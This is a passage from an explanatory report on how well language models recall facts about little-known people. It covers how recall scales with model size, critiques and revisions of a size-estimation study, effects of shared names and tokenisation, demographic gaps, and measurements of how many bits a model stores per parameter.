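A model with 1 billion parameters should therefore score about 24%, since log₁₀ 1 is 0. For 30 billion, the logarithm is 1.48, so the expected score is 24.2 + 23.5, or about 48%. For 1 trillion (N = 1,000), the logarithm is 3 and the expected score is about 72%.

The table breaks these averages down by tier for five models that fall close to the line, showing each model's percentage score in each tier. The last row shows how many points the score in each tier rises per tenfold increase in model size, fitted across all 93 models.

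| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99 | 99 | 68 | 34 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 47 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 98 | 98 | 90 | 69 | 28 | 6 | 4 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 (1T) | 99 | 99 | 97 | 85 | 69 | 22 | 12 | 69 |
| *Points per tenfold increase* | 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

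The 1-billion-parameter Llama can recall capitals and famous composers but almost nothing from tier 4 upwards. An 8-billion-parameter model correctly answers about half of the tier 3 questions. Getting half of tier 4 takes roughly 70 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5 72B scored 49%), and half of tier 5 takes roughly 400 billion (Llama 4 Maverick scored 51%). None of the open models reached half of tier 6. The best was the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 46% when it reasoned step by step before answering.

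Each further tier of obscurity takes several times as many parameters as the one before. This fits *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which suggests that the popularity threshold falls only slowly as models grow.

### How S-curves add up to a line

Within a single tier, Li describes the score as an S-shaped function of size:

tier score = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(log N − m)))

L is the highest score models can reach on the tier, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is its midpoint, the value of log N at which a model reaches half of L. Well below the midpoint, models recall almost none of the tier's facts, and making them somewhat larger hardly helps. Near the midpoint the score climbs quickly, and above it the curve flattens because little is left to learn.

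The midpoints of harder tiers lie at larger sizes, so one tier starts to climb as another levels off. Suppose the score on every tier rose from 0 to 100%, and each midpoint were at eight times the size of the previous one. A tenfold increase in size would then span about 1.1 tiers. Each tier counts for a seventh of the overall score, so this would add about 16 points, close to the 15.9 that Li found. Outside the range of the midpoints, the line would have to flatten, because the score must stay between 0 and 100%.

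The straight line is therefore partly a result of how Li built the test. Each landmark of known size is 4 to 15 times larger than the one before, and every tier has equal weight. A test with more easy or more very hard questions would give a different slope. The 15.9 points are a gain on this set of questions and do not mean that a model ten times larger knows 15.9% more of all facts.

Choosing the questions with landmarks also inflates the landmarks' own scores. Kimi K2.5, which defines tier 5, scored 92% on it, while Kimi K2, a model of the same size from the same company, scored 69%. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 94% on the tier it defines, while the slightly larger Qwen 3 0.6B scored 47%. Other differences between these models may account for part of the gaps. Li checked for the problem by leaving each model out of the fit in turn and predicting it from the others, which barely lowered R² (from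 0.910 to 0.907). But a landmark left out of the fit has still influenced which questions are in its tier.

An R² of 0.91 still leaves a good deal of scatter. When Li used the line to estimate a model's size from its score, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 72% of estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third to about three times the estimate. In terms of score, that is roughly 8 percentage points in either direction, so a 30-billion-parameter model could plausibly score as low as 40% or as high as 56%.

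Li also left out some open models that refused unusually often or that later training seemed to have damaged. In a wider set of 100 open models, used for a different analysis, R² is 0.81. Individual models can score far above or below the line. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored 75%, the score the line predicts for a model five times its size. Its 1.6-trillion-parameter relative, V4 Pro, scored only 60% without step-by-step reasoning.

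### Total and active parameters

Li also found that total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did across 41 mixture-of-experts models (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). This makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts (the parts of the model that it switches between), because the facts needed for different questions may be stored in different experts.

The difference between the two R² values probably exaggerates the advantage of total parameters. Active counts mostly fall between about 10 and 40 billion, which leaves little variation for a fit to explain. The two researchers who re-ran the first version's analysis pointed out that the gap was much smaller in its typical error when estimating size, which was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

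Comparisons within one model family are more convincing. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, scored 54.8%. The dense Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 44.1% and 51.8%, and the fitted line predicts only about 32% for a model with 3 billion. In the older Qwen3 family, the mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters scored 44.8%, between the dense models with 14 and 32 billion. Staufer's results for people suggested the same pattern from a single pair of models, and these comparisons make it considerably more credible.

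A model can therefore need little compute to run and still recall many obscure facts. The total size of a mixture-of-experts model is the better guide to what it might recall about little-known people.

### Newer models of the same size

Small models have become much better at reasoning since 2023. To find out whether they also recall more facts, Li predicted the scores of 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, from their size and release date. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true change could be zero.

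Li repeated the calculation for other tests, using developers' published scores. These calculations include fewer models, and the number varies by test because developers do not report results for every one.

| Test | What it covers | Models | Change at fixed size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | obscure facts | 100 | +0.13 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 |
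| MMLU | school and university subjects | 30 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 25 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 30 | +1.99 |

Li compared these results with the "densing law", a proposed rule that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If the rule applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month, or 15 a year. The data clearly rule out a rise that fast, but they don't refute the rule for other abilities, which it was meant to describe.

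Li's explanation is that reasoning can be compressed but facts cannot. A better training method can teach a model one general procedure that solves many problems, but it can't teach the model to work out when a particular museum opened. If the museum could have opened in any of 500 years, storing the year takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500 ≈ 9), however well the model reasons.

Small recent models may know somewhat more than older ones of the same size. An increase of 0.13 points a month adds up to about 4 points over the whole period, roughly the gain from doubling a model's size. At the top of the confidence interval, the gain would be closer to 11 points. Newer models also tend to refuse more often, which could hide some improvement because a refusal scores zero. Still, any gain has been far smaller than the gain in reasoning. A new 8-billion-parameter model may seem much more capable than one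 from 2023, but that is no reason to expect it to recall many more little-known people.

### Problems with the first version

The first version attracted attention mainly because Li used the fitted line in reverse to estimate the undisclosed sizes of closed models. Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers then re-ran the published code and found that this figure depended heavily on a step the paper had not disclosed.

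In that version, a wrong answer scored −1 and a refusal 0, to discourage guessing, so a model that guessed a lot could get a negative score in a hard tier. According to the paper, these scores were left negative, but the code set them to zero. For example, Gemma 3 27B was right on 8% of tier 7 and wrong on 91% in the revised data, so its score would be −83% under the paper's rule and 0 under the code's.

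Small models guess wrong more often than large ones, so the floor raised their scores most and flattened the line. On a flatter line, the same high score corresponds to a much larger model.

The two researchers also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. Some had more than one defensible answer. For example, the founding of Oxford University could be dated to the first evidence of teaching in 1096 or to a royal charter in 1248. Questions about researchers were the worst affected. For 86 of these 345 questions (a quarter), the publication database listed at least two people with the same name and 50 or more citations each. A model could recall facts about one of them and still be marked wrong because the question was about another.

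Removing the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. It also worsened the fit to open models, reducing R² from 0.917 to 0.815. The two researchers did not consider 1.5 trillion a reliable estimate either. Their corrections changed the estimate for Kimi K2.5, which actually has about 1 trillion parameters, from 3.1 trillion to 0.68 trillion.

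The paper's author accepted the criticism in a public reply, explaining that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them before release. The reply's estimates of GPT-5.5's size ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across 12 combinations of penalty, floor and choice of models. The author concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and that the paper should have given a range.

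### The revised paper

The revision removes the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. Li also ran a new check for shared names, which flagged 89 questions, 59 of them about researchers. It flagged fewer than the outside check did, partly because it counted only namesakes who had at least 100 citations and worked at a different institution. Removing the 89 questions raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910.

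| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Open models in the fit | 89 | 93 |
| Points per tenfold increase in size | 14.7 | 15.9 |
| R² of the fit | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| R² for mixture-of-experts models, total parameters | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| R² for mixture-of-experts models, active parameters | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Change at fixed size, points per month | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Estimated size of GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

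The revised paper's abstract still has several of the old figures. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, wide enough to include the original estimate and, just about, the outside correction.

A penalty of a quarter of a mark fits the open models slightly better than no penalty (R² of 0.936), but Li prefers a rule with nothing to adjust. The choice matters most for models that refuse or guess unusually often. Raising the penalty from zero to two marks increases the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses, from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters. It lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

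Mistakes in the questions are a more serious concern for little-known people. In one audit, Li found 16 names in tier 7 that did not belong to computer scientists. The database profiles were of chemists, virologists and others with the same name, and Li replaced them. In another audit, Li corrected the answers to five tier 7 questions about other subjects, and all five moved down to tier 5 because models had already been answering them correctly. Some questions therefore seem extremely obscure only because the reference data is wrong, and that data is likely to be least reliable for the people about whom least has been written.

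The main findings about open models held up much better than the estimates for closed ones. After the two outside researchers made both corrections, scores still rose steadily with the logarithm of size, and total parameters remained the better predictor for mixture-of-experts models. The researchers tested the time trend most thoroughly, allowing for differences between developers and between model families, and dropping first the step-by-step reasoning versions and then the landmarks. In every case, scores at a fixed size changed by no more than 0.4 points a month, far less than the densing law would imply.

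## Why is one little-known person remembered and another lost?

Model size roughly determines how obscure a person a model can recall, but it can't explain why the same model recalls one researcher and not another with a similar record. To investigate this, Li took the 345 computer-science researchers from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and compared public records of their work with how often 140 models recognised each of them.

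### Citations

The records come from OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications, and include the number of times other papers have cited each researcher's work.

| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition (%) | Share whom most models recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 36 | 7 | 0 |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16 | 10 |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24 | 19 |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38 | 37 |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52 | 61 |
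| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59 | 69 |

The 7% in the first row is about 10 of the 140 models, and some of those successes may be lucky guesses at the researcher's subfield.

The correlation between recognition and the logarithm of citations is 0.59, so citations account for about a third of the variation in recognition between people (0.59² ≈ 0.35). Adding the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each) barely changes that share.

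Wide recognition seems to require more than a few citations, but even a very high count doesn't guarantee it. Nobody with fewer than 50 citations reached a recognition rate of 15%, while about 10 of the 32 researchers with at least 10,000 citations went unrecognized by at least half the models.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, used a stricter test. They gave 36 models a person's name, role, employer and field, and asked what else the models knew. An answer counted only if it included a specific, true fact that the question did not give away. Invented people scored 2% at most, so guessing adds very little. Among 603 researchers with between 500 and 30,000 citations, citation counts explained only 22% of the variation, though a narrower range leaves less for them to explain. The follow-up is not an independent check, because it shares its first author with the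 original study and AI agents again did most of the work.

Li proposes three causes for the rest of the variation: attachment to a widely used tool, the rarity of the name, and how much people write about the field. The main figures for all three come from the full sample of 345. Li also examined 20 people more closely, which provided examples and one further claim about machine learning. Li chose them from machine learning and "systems" (networking, operating systems, hardware and security) to cover the combinations of high or low citations with high or low recognition.

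### A widely used tool

Some researchers in the full sample are connected to a tool that has its own Wikipedia page or at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects with stars. At least 86% of models recognised these researchers, however few citations they had. On average, 34% of models recognised researchers with similar citation counts but no such tool.

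In the audit, 69% of models recognised a researcher with only 318 citations who has links to a popular system for storing files across many computers, and 59% recognised a teacher with 850 citations and a free online course on programming languages. Li suggests that tutorials, documentation and blog posts about a tool repeat its maker's name, while a paper's author appears mainly in bibliographies. This is plausible, but Li did not count such documents, and people who make popular tools may also give more talks or work for better-known employers.

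The follow-up suggests a smaller advantage. The recognition rate was 65% for the 84 people who had introduced a named method and 46% for ordinary researchers. In 7 of 10 pairs of a tool and its maker, more models recognised the tool than the maker. The largest gap was for a software library that 78% of models recognised, while 22% recognised the programmer who made it. None of the models' answers about the library named the programmer. A popular tool presumably makes its maker easier for models to recognise only if the text about the tool includes the maker's name.

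Li and Shi also mentioned the tool in the question about its maker. Recognition fell by an average of 1 percentage point across 11 pairs, so the models did not seem to contain facts that a hint could bring out.

Appearing in a long list of names helps very little. Only about a tenth of models recognised the typical author of two famous AI reports with very long author lists. Models trained before one of the reports came out recognised its authors 1% of the time, compared with 12% for later models. But the later models also did 35 points better on comparison groups that the report could not have affected, so the rise is weak evidence that the report made its authors better known.

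The same pattern appears in Li and Shi's test of models on all 103 medallists from a 2009 Chinese programming contest. Gold medallists scored 10% on average and bronze medallists 2%, and 28 of the 49 bronze medallists went unrecognised by every model. The few who scored higher had mostly gone on to publish research or build things under their own names.

### A shared name

Li compared researchers with distinctive names with those who have common East Asian surnames and short or abbreviated given names. In the full sample, models recognised 44.6% of the first group and 22.6% of the second, after adjustment for citations.

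A shared name makes learning harder because, as *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) points out, the model has to use context to work out which person the name refers to. Suppose 20 documents describe a networking researcher and 2,000 describe other people with the same name. Training then mostly teaches the model to follow that name with facts about the others. The researcher's 20 documents can still teach the model something, but only if the surrounding text clearly distinguishes the researcher from the others.

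A shared name can make even a moderately famous person harder for models to recognise. Only 57% of models recognised a researcher who led work on a well-known training method and has about 15,000 citations. Li attributes this to the researcher sharing a name with a film director and other professionals.

A model may give a little-known person a celebrity's biography even if their names differ by a letter. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on slightly altered versions of public figures' names. The model took 66% of them for the public figure, but claimed to know only 3% to 5% of the control names.

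The gap between 44.6% and 22.6% probably exaggerates how much a shared name harms a model's memory, for two reasons. First, a model gets no credit for true facts about a namesake, and these figures still include the names that Li's later check flagged as shared. Second, OpenAlex sometimes merges the records of people with the same name, so a researcher with few citations can appear to have tens of thousands. The models' ordinary failure to recognise an obscure person then looks like an effect of the shared name. Adjusting for citations can't correct this when the citation count is wrong.

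The audit found several such errors. One systems researcher appeared to have 46,000 citations but only 6% recognition; the citations belonged to a namesake in another field. Li's table lists three highly cited systems researchers whom few models recognised and marks two as mistaken identities, but the text says three out of four were. Either way, most of the striking cases of "famous but forgotten" researchers came from bad data. These errors also weaken the measured link between citations and recognition, so accurate citation counts might explain more than a third of the variation in recognition.

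### A field that people write about

In the full sample, the 43 programming-language researchers and the 62 computer-security researchers average almost the same number of citations, about 2,600. Models recognised the programming-language researchers 44% of the time and the security researchers 28% of the time. The 32 researchers in computer architecture, the design of processors and other hardware, average more citations (about 3,150), but models recognised them only 18% of the time.

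Li suggests that some fields generate many more tutorials, course notes and blog posts, but did not measure this. A few highly cited people can also raise a field's average, so typical researchers may differ between fields with the same average. Some of the other groups are too small to draw firm conclusions from. Information retrieval has the highest recognition, at 57%, but includes only seven people.

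There is much less evidence for the claim about machine learning. Li reports that no machine-learning researcher fell below 43%, including doctoral students with fewer than 300 citations, and attributes this to the amount of online discussion about the field. But the main question set leaves out machine learning, so this result comes from the audit, whose table lists only six researchers in the field.

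Li combines the causes into a rough formula that multiplies citations, rarity of name, attachment to a tool, and discussion of the field, with each factor changing recognition two- to fivefold. Li did not fit this formula to the data, and it can't hold for everyone, since a recognition rate of 59% can't double without exceeding 100%.

### How names become tokens

A model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, keeps common strings whole and splits rarer ones. "Emily" may be one token, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". The model then has to learn to treat the pieces as one name, and Badhe and colleagues list this splitting among the reasons models lose rare knowledge.

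Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenisers. Only 23,095 of the names, less than 5%, are a single token in at least one tokeniser, and 4,052 are a single token in all 12.

In a set of 7,469 fairly common names, 50% of those associated with men were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 26% of those associated with women. The figures were 47% for names associated with white voters, 46% for Asian and Pacific Islander voters, and 18% for Black voters. The names' frequency and length explain only part of these differences. After adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token (the chance that a name is one divided by the chance that it isn't) were 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black voters as for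 those associated with white voters.

Nayeem and Rafiei compared 200 pairs of names, each with one name that was a single token and one that was split into several. The names were matched on frequency, length and associated ethnicity and gender. Within the models, the two kinds of name differed in how strongly they were associated with words such as "excellent" or "worried". This shows that models process the names differently, but not that splitting causes the difference. A name that appears often in training text may be more likely both to get its own token and to be stored more strongly in the parameters. The study did not test whether models recall people with split names less well.

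Splitting also doesn't explain well why East Asian researchers in Li's sample were recognized less often. In the Florida data, names associated with Asian voters were about as likely as white voters' names to be a single token, and more likely after adjustment. The comparison is loose because the Florida study covers only first names, but it suggests that shared names are the more important cause.

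A model's familiarity with a particular spelling of a name seems to matter more than the number of tokens the name is split into. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models handled Arabic place names worst when the name was a single token, especially if that token was also an ordinary word. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models matched names in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, to their Latin spellings. Names split into more tokens were less likely to be matched, but two models that used about half as many tokens as a third had similar problems. Replacing the Devanagari names with the Latin spellings people actually use helped, but automatic conversion to Latin letters did not reliably help.

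### Facts that survive and facts that don't

A model that recognises someone may still contain few facts about them, because every document about a person repeats the name but few give details such as a date of birth.

Li's Wikidata questions show this pattern for institutions, places and structures such as museums and bridges. The table groups the questions by how many Wikipedia language editions cover the subject. It compares questions whose answer is a name with those whose answer is a year, usually the year of founding.

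| Wikipedia editions | Questions | Names recalled (%) | Years recalled (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4 | 53.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8 | 47.3 | 25.5 |

The gap is small for obscure subjects because models recall both kinds of fact poorly. It widens for prominent subjects because extra coverage repeats the name far more often than the year. The last row has only 39 questions, so its drop in recalled years may be due to chance or a different mix of subjects.

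Recall also depends on the kind of text that mentions a subject. Models recalled the founding years of journals 20 points more often than the number of Wikipedia editions would predict, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. Bibliographies often put journal names next to years. A town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article, while other pages mention the town when discussing weather or sport.

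Li concludes that recall depends on "effective mention frequency", the number of documents that state a fact and clearly connect it to the right name. Li infers this number rather than counting it, but it is consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' document counts. *LMEnt* (2025) adds that the frequency of a fact does not fully explain whether a model learns it. Whether a passage uses a person's name or only a pronoun or description also seems to matter.

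Models also recall some facts about people better than others. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the correct gender for more than 99.9% of the public figures it recognised, the correct occupation for 93% and the correct country of residence for 87%. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model on 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The model recalled their citizenship best and did poorly on who had influenced them. Some of the difference is probably due to models guessing from names.

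### Gender, country and language

The sources that models learn from cover some groups much more fully than others. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) found that women make up 28.7% of the people whose gender Wikidata records. Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of Wikidata's citizenship entries. Tests that draw their subjects from Wikidata inherit this imbalance.

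The evidence that models also recall women less well is thin. Among computer-science faculty, Li and Shi found recognition 8.5 points higher for 252 men than for 77 women, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In two other groups of researchers, the gaps were 2.5 and 5.5 points and could easily be due to chance. These comparisons don't adjust for seniority or citations, and they rely on software that infers gender from first names and can't classify most East Asian names.

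Other studies found no simple pattern. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found that a large set of statements drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 favoured women in some respects, but that this reversed for countries where English is not the main language. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models to recommend academic papers and found that the authors' mix of gender, race and nationality did not differ significantly from the real one. But the papers a model recommends probably have well-known authors, so this result is little evidence about obscure ones.

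Regional differences are clearer, though not always for people. *ListQA* (2026) found that models of every size and family did worst on questions about Africa and Asia, so the gap remained in larger models. For computer-science faculty, Li and Shi report recognition rates of 64% in the United States and 33% in China. They call the contrast firm, but the Chinese group has only eight people and the comparison does not adjust for citations.

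Their data on 258 news events suggest a reason for such gaps. Once they adjusted for how often people had viewed an event's English Wikipedia page, events in most regions were recognized at rates within 3 points of those in English-speaking countries. Only South and Southeast Asia lagged further behind, by about 7 points. If people follow the same pattern, someone's country matters mainly because it affects how much English text mentions them.

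The pattern also varies between models. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models to list researchers' co-authors and compared highly cited researchers with less cited ones. The effect of citations was strongest in East and Southeast Asia for Llama 4 Scout, but in South and Central America for Mixtral 8x7B.

Whether a model recalls a fact about someone can also depend on the language of the question. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that recall in each language depends mainly on how often the fact occurs in training, with limited help from other languages. According to *Paths Not Taken* (2025), models first retrieve a fact in an English-centred form and then translate it, and either step can fail.

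Li and Shi, by contrast, found almost no effect when they repeated 240 of their questions in Chinese. No group's recognition rate changed by more than 4 points. The largest individual gains were among Chinese researchers and medallists whom few models recognised. Three models (8%) recognised one of them in English, and eight (22%) did in Chinese. Some such jumps will happen by chance among so many people, but testing only in English may miss someone whom a model knows mainly from Chinese text.

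## How many facts about people fit into a model's parameters?

Facts about any person take up some of a model's limited capacity. Researchers have measured this capacity by training small models on more and more invented facts until no more fit. Their results imply that a model with one billion parameters could in principle hold basic facts about tens of millions of people, though real models of that size recall facts about far fewer.

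### Counting a biography in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Eight such answers can identify one of 256 equally likely values, because 2⁸ = 256. In general, identifying one of n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used this to measure how much a model stores. (A different Li wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.) They invented people and had a program draw each person's attributes at random from fixed lists, so no model could have learned about these people elsewhere. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. The table shows how many values each attribute can take and how many bits it therefore contains.

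| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | depends on employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds no information because each employer has only one city. The total depends on the lists of possible values as well as on the number of attributes. The invented people in *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) also have six attributes but only 33.39 bits of information each, partly because their birth dates omit the year.

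Real attributes usually contain fewer bits than such a count suggests, because some values are much more common than others. If 90% of a group share one of two possible values, the attribute contains 0.47 bits per person on average, not 1. Some attributes, such as native language, can also be partly guessed from a person's name. But a real biography contains many more than six facts.

### Two bits per parameter

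Allen-Zhu and Li turned each person's attributes into sentences, choosing from 50 templates per attribute and shuffling the order, so the model almost never saw the same biography twice. They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, most of them based on GPT-2, on up to 20 million people. They then calculated how many bits each model had stored per parameter:

R = N × [log₂(N₀ ÷ e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ ÷ e^p₂)] ÷ P

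N is the number of people and P is the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. p₁ is the model's average loss on a person's name, and p₂ is its average loss on all their attributes together.

If the model gives every correct attribute a probability of 1, p₂ is zero and each person counts for the full 47.6 bits. If it has learned only the lists and gives every option on them the same probability, p₂ equals ln S₀ and the attributes add no bits. Between these extremes, a model gets partial credit, so one that has narrowed someone's employer down to two equally likely companies gets 7 of the 8 bits, although it would name the wrong company half the time. A model can therefore store many bits about people without answering many questions about them correctly.

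After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all of their training data when it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. After only 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

These exposures can all come from a single pass over the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the capital of the United States might appear a million times in a large web crawl. A retired dentist's birthplace might appear only once.

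The models could use most of the stored information to answer questions, not only to reproduce memorised text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models further on questions about half of the people, then tested them on questions about the other half. The models answered almost as well as they completed the original biographies. Only models at their capacity limit did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2.

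Varied wording was essential for the model to be able to answer questions about the facts it stored. When it saw one fixed biography of each person 1,000 times, it still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models could use almost none of this kind of knowledge to answer questions. If a little-known person's only biography appears in identical form on many websites, it may therefore take up capacity without enabling the model to answer questions about that person.

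The figure of 2 bits held for several model designs. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used less than 9% of its parameters for each token, but a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter, counting all parameters in both models. This supports Li's finding that total size matters more than active size. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applied the same test to models that run the same layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that this repetition does not increase capacity, which makes sense because it adds computation but no parameters.

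### How many people could a model hold?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, enough for 42 million people at 47.6 bits each. At the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found after 100 exposures, the model could hold 21 million.

The model also has to store the names. If it holds 40 million of the 160 million possible names, recording which ones takes about log₂(160 ÷ 40) = 2 bits per person, which lowers the number of people it can hold from 42 million to about 40 million. Real names are more varied. With a thousand times as many possible names, each would take about 12 bits, and the model could hold about 33 million people.

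By the same arithmetic, storing six attributes for each of the eight billion people alive today would take about 190 billion parameters, not counting the parameters needed for names. Many current models are larger than that, so a lack of storage alone can't explain why they recall so few people.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store 2 bits per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. They believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they estimate contain up to 20.5 billion words. That would mean these sources hold under 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't measure this, and it depends heavily on which details count as knowledge, so the comparison is much less certain than the figure of 2 bits per parameter.

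### Low-value text and marked sources

The models in these experiments were trained only on the biographies they were supposed to learn. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li made the training data more like a web corpus by taking only an eighth of the tokens from those biographies. The rest came from the biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them.

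Adding this text greatly reduced how much the models stored about the people they were supposed to learn. The table converts the reported losses into approximate bits per parameter. The last column is for models trained with a special marker at the start of every useful biography.

| Exposures to each useful fact | Useful text only | With low-value text | With low-value text, useful text marked |
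|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | – | 0.3 | 1 |
| 600 | – | 0.7 | – |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.8 | – |

At 0.05 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters would store facts about roughly one million people instead of 21 million. Repeating each fact more often in training recovered much of the loss, but models trained with the low-value text still stored less after 1,000 exposures than models trained without it stored after 100.

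The extra text made the models store less about the people in the useful text because it kept introducing new facts that the models saw too rarely to learn, not because of its amount. When the extra text repeated the same 1,000 people, the models stored as much about the people in the useful text as before.

The marker reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar effect by putting the web domain, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each document. The model would learn on its own during training which domains are useful. If the method works as well on real text, it would presumably improve a model's knowledge of people with Wikipedia pages much more than its knowledge of people who appear only on obscure sites.

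The low-value text in this experiment also resembles the long tail, since it describes millions of people who each appear only a few times. The results therefore suggest that a model learns almost nothing about such people and that text about them makes it harder for the model to learn about anyone else.

### Memorising random strings

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead of facts to estimate that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model may predict an ordinary sentence well because it has stored that sentence, which the researchers call unintended memorisation, or because it has learned how English works, which they call generalisation. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it.

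Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, use the same method. Their strings have 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a string contains 704. If the model gives a string the probability p, then

memorised bits = 704 − log₂(1 ÷ p), or zero if this is negative

A model that has learned nothing gives each string a probability of 1 in 2⁷⁰⁴, so it has memorised 0 bits. If training raises the probability of a string to 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the model has memorised 604 bits of that string. The researchers add up the bits over all the strings, train on larger and larger sets until the total stops rising, and take that maximum as the model's capacity.

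Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 bits per parameter for a model with 2.2 million parameters, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same numerical precision. After only a sixteenth of the full training time, the measurements were 14% to 34% lower, depending on which parameters the researchers trained.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are compatible because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the sentences that express them and which attributes belong to which name. Morris and colleagues count everything the model stores about strings that contain no language to learn. The higher figure is therefore closer to a model's total storage, while the lower one estimates how much it can store as facts about named people. Li takes the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

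Neither 2 nor 3.6 bits per parameter is a fixed property of all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter. For real people, though, the choice between 2 and 3.6 matters little. It changes the estimate for a one-billion-parameter model from 42 million people to 76 million, while low-value text in the training data alone reduced capacity by up to 20 times.

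Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. The models memorised individual texts until their capacity was full. With more training data, they memorised less of each text and relied more on general patterns. A real training corpus far exceeds a model's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. The 2.1 terabytes of text that Kandpal and colleagues searched come to about 17 trillion bits, which is several hundred times as much, and compression can't shrink text by that factor.

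### Facts from real databases

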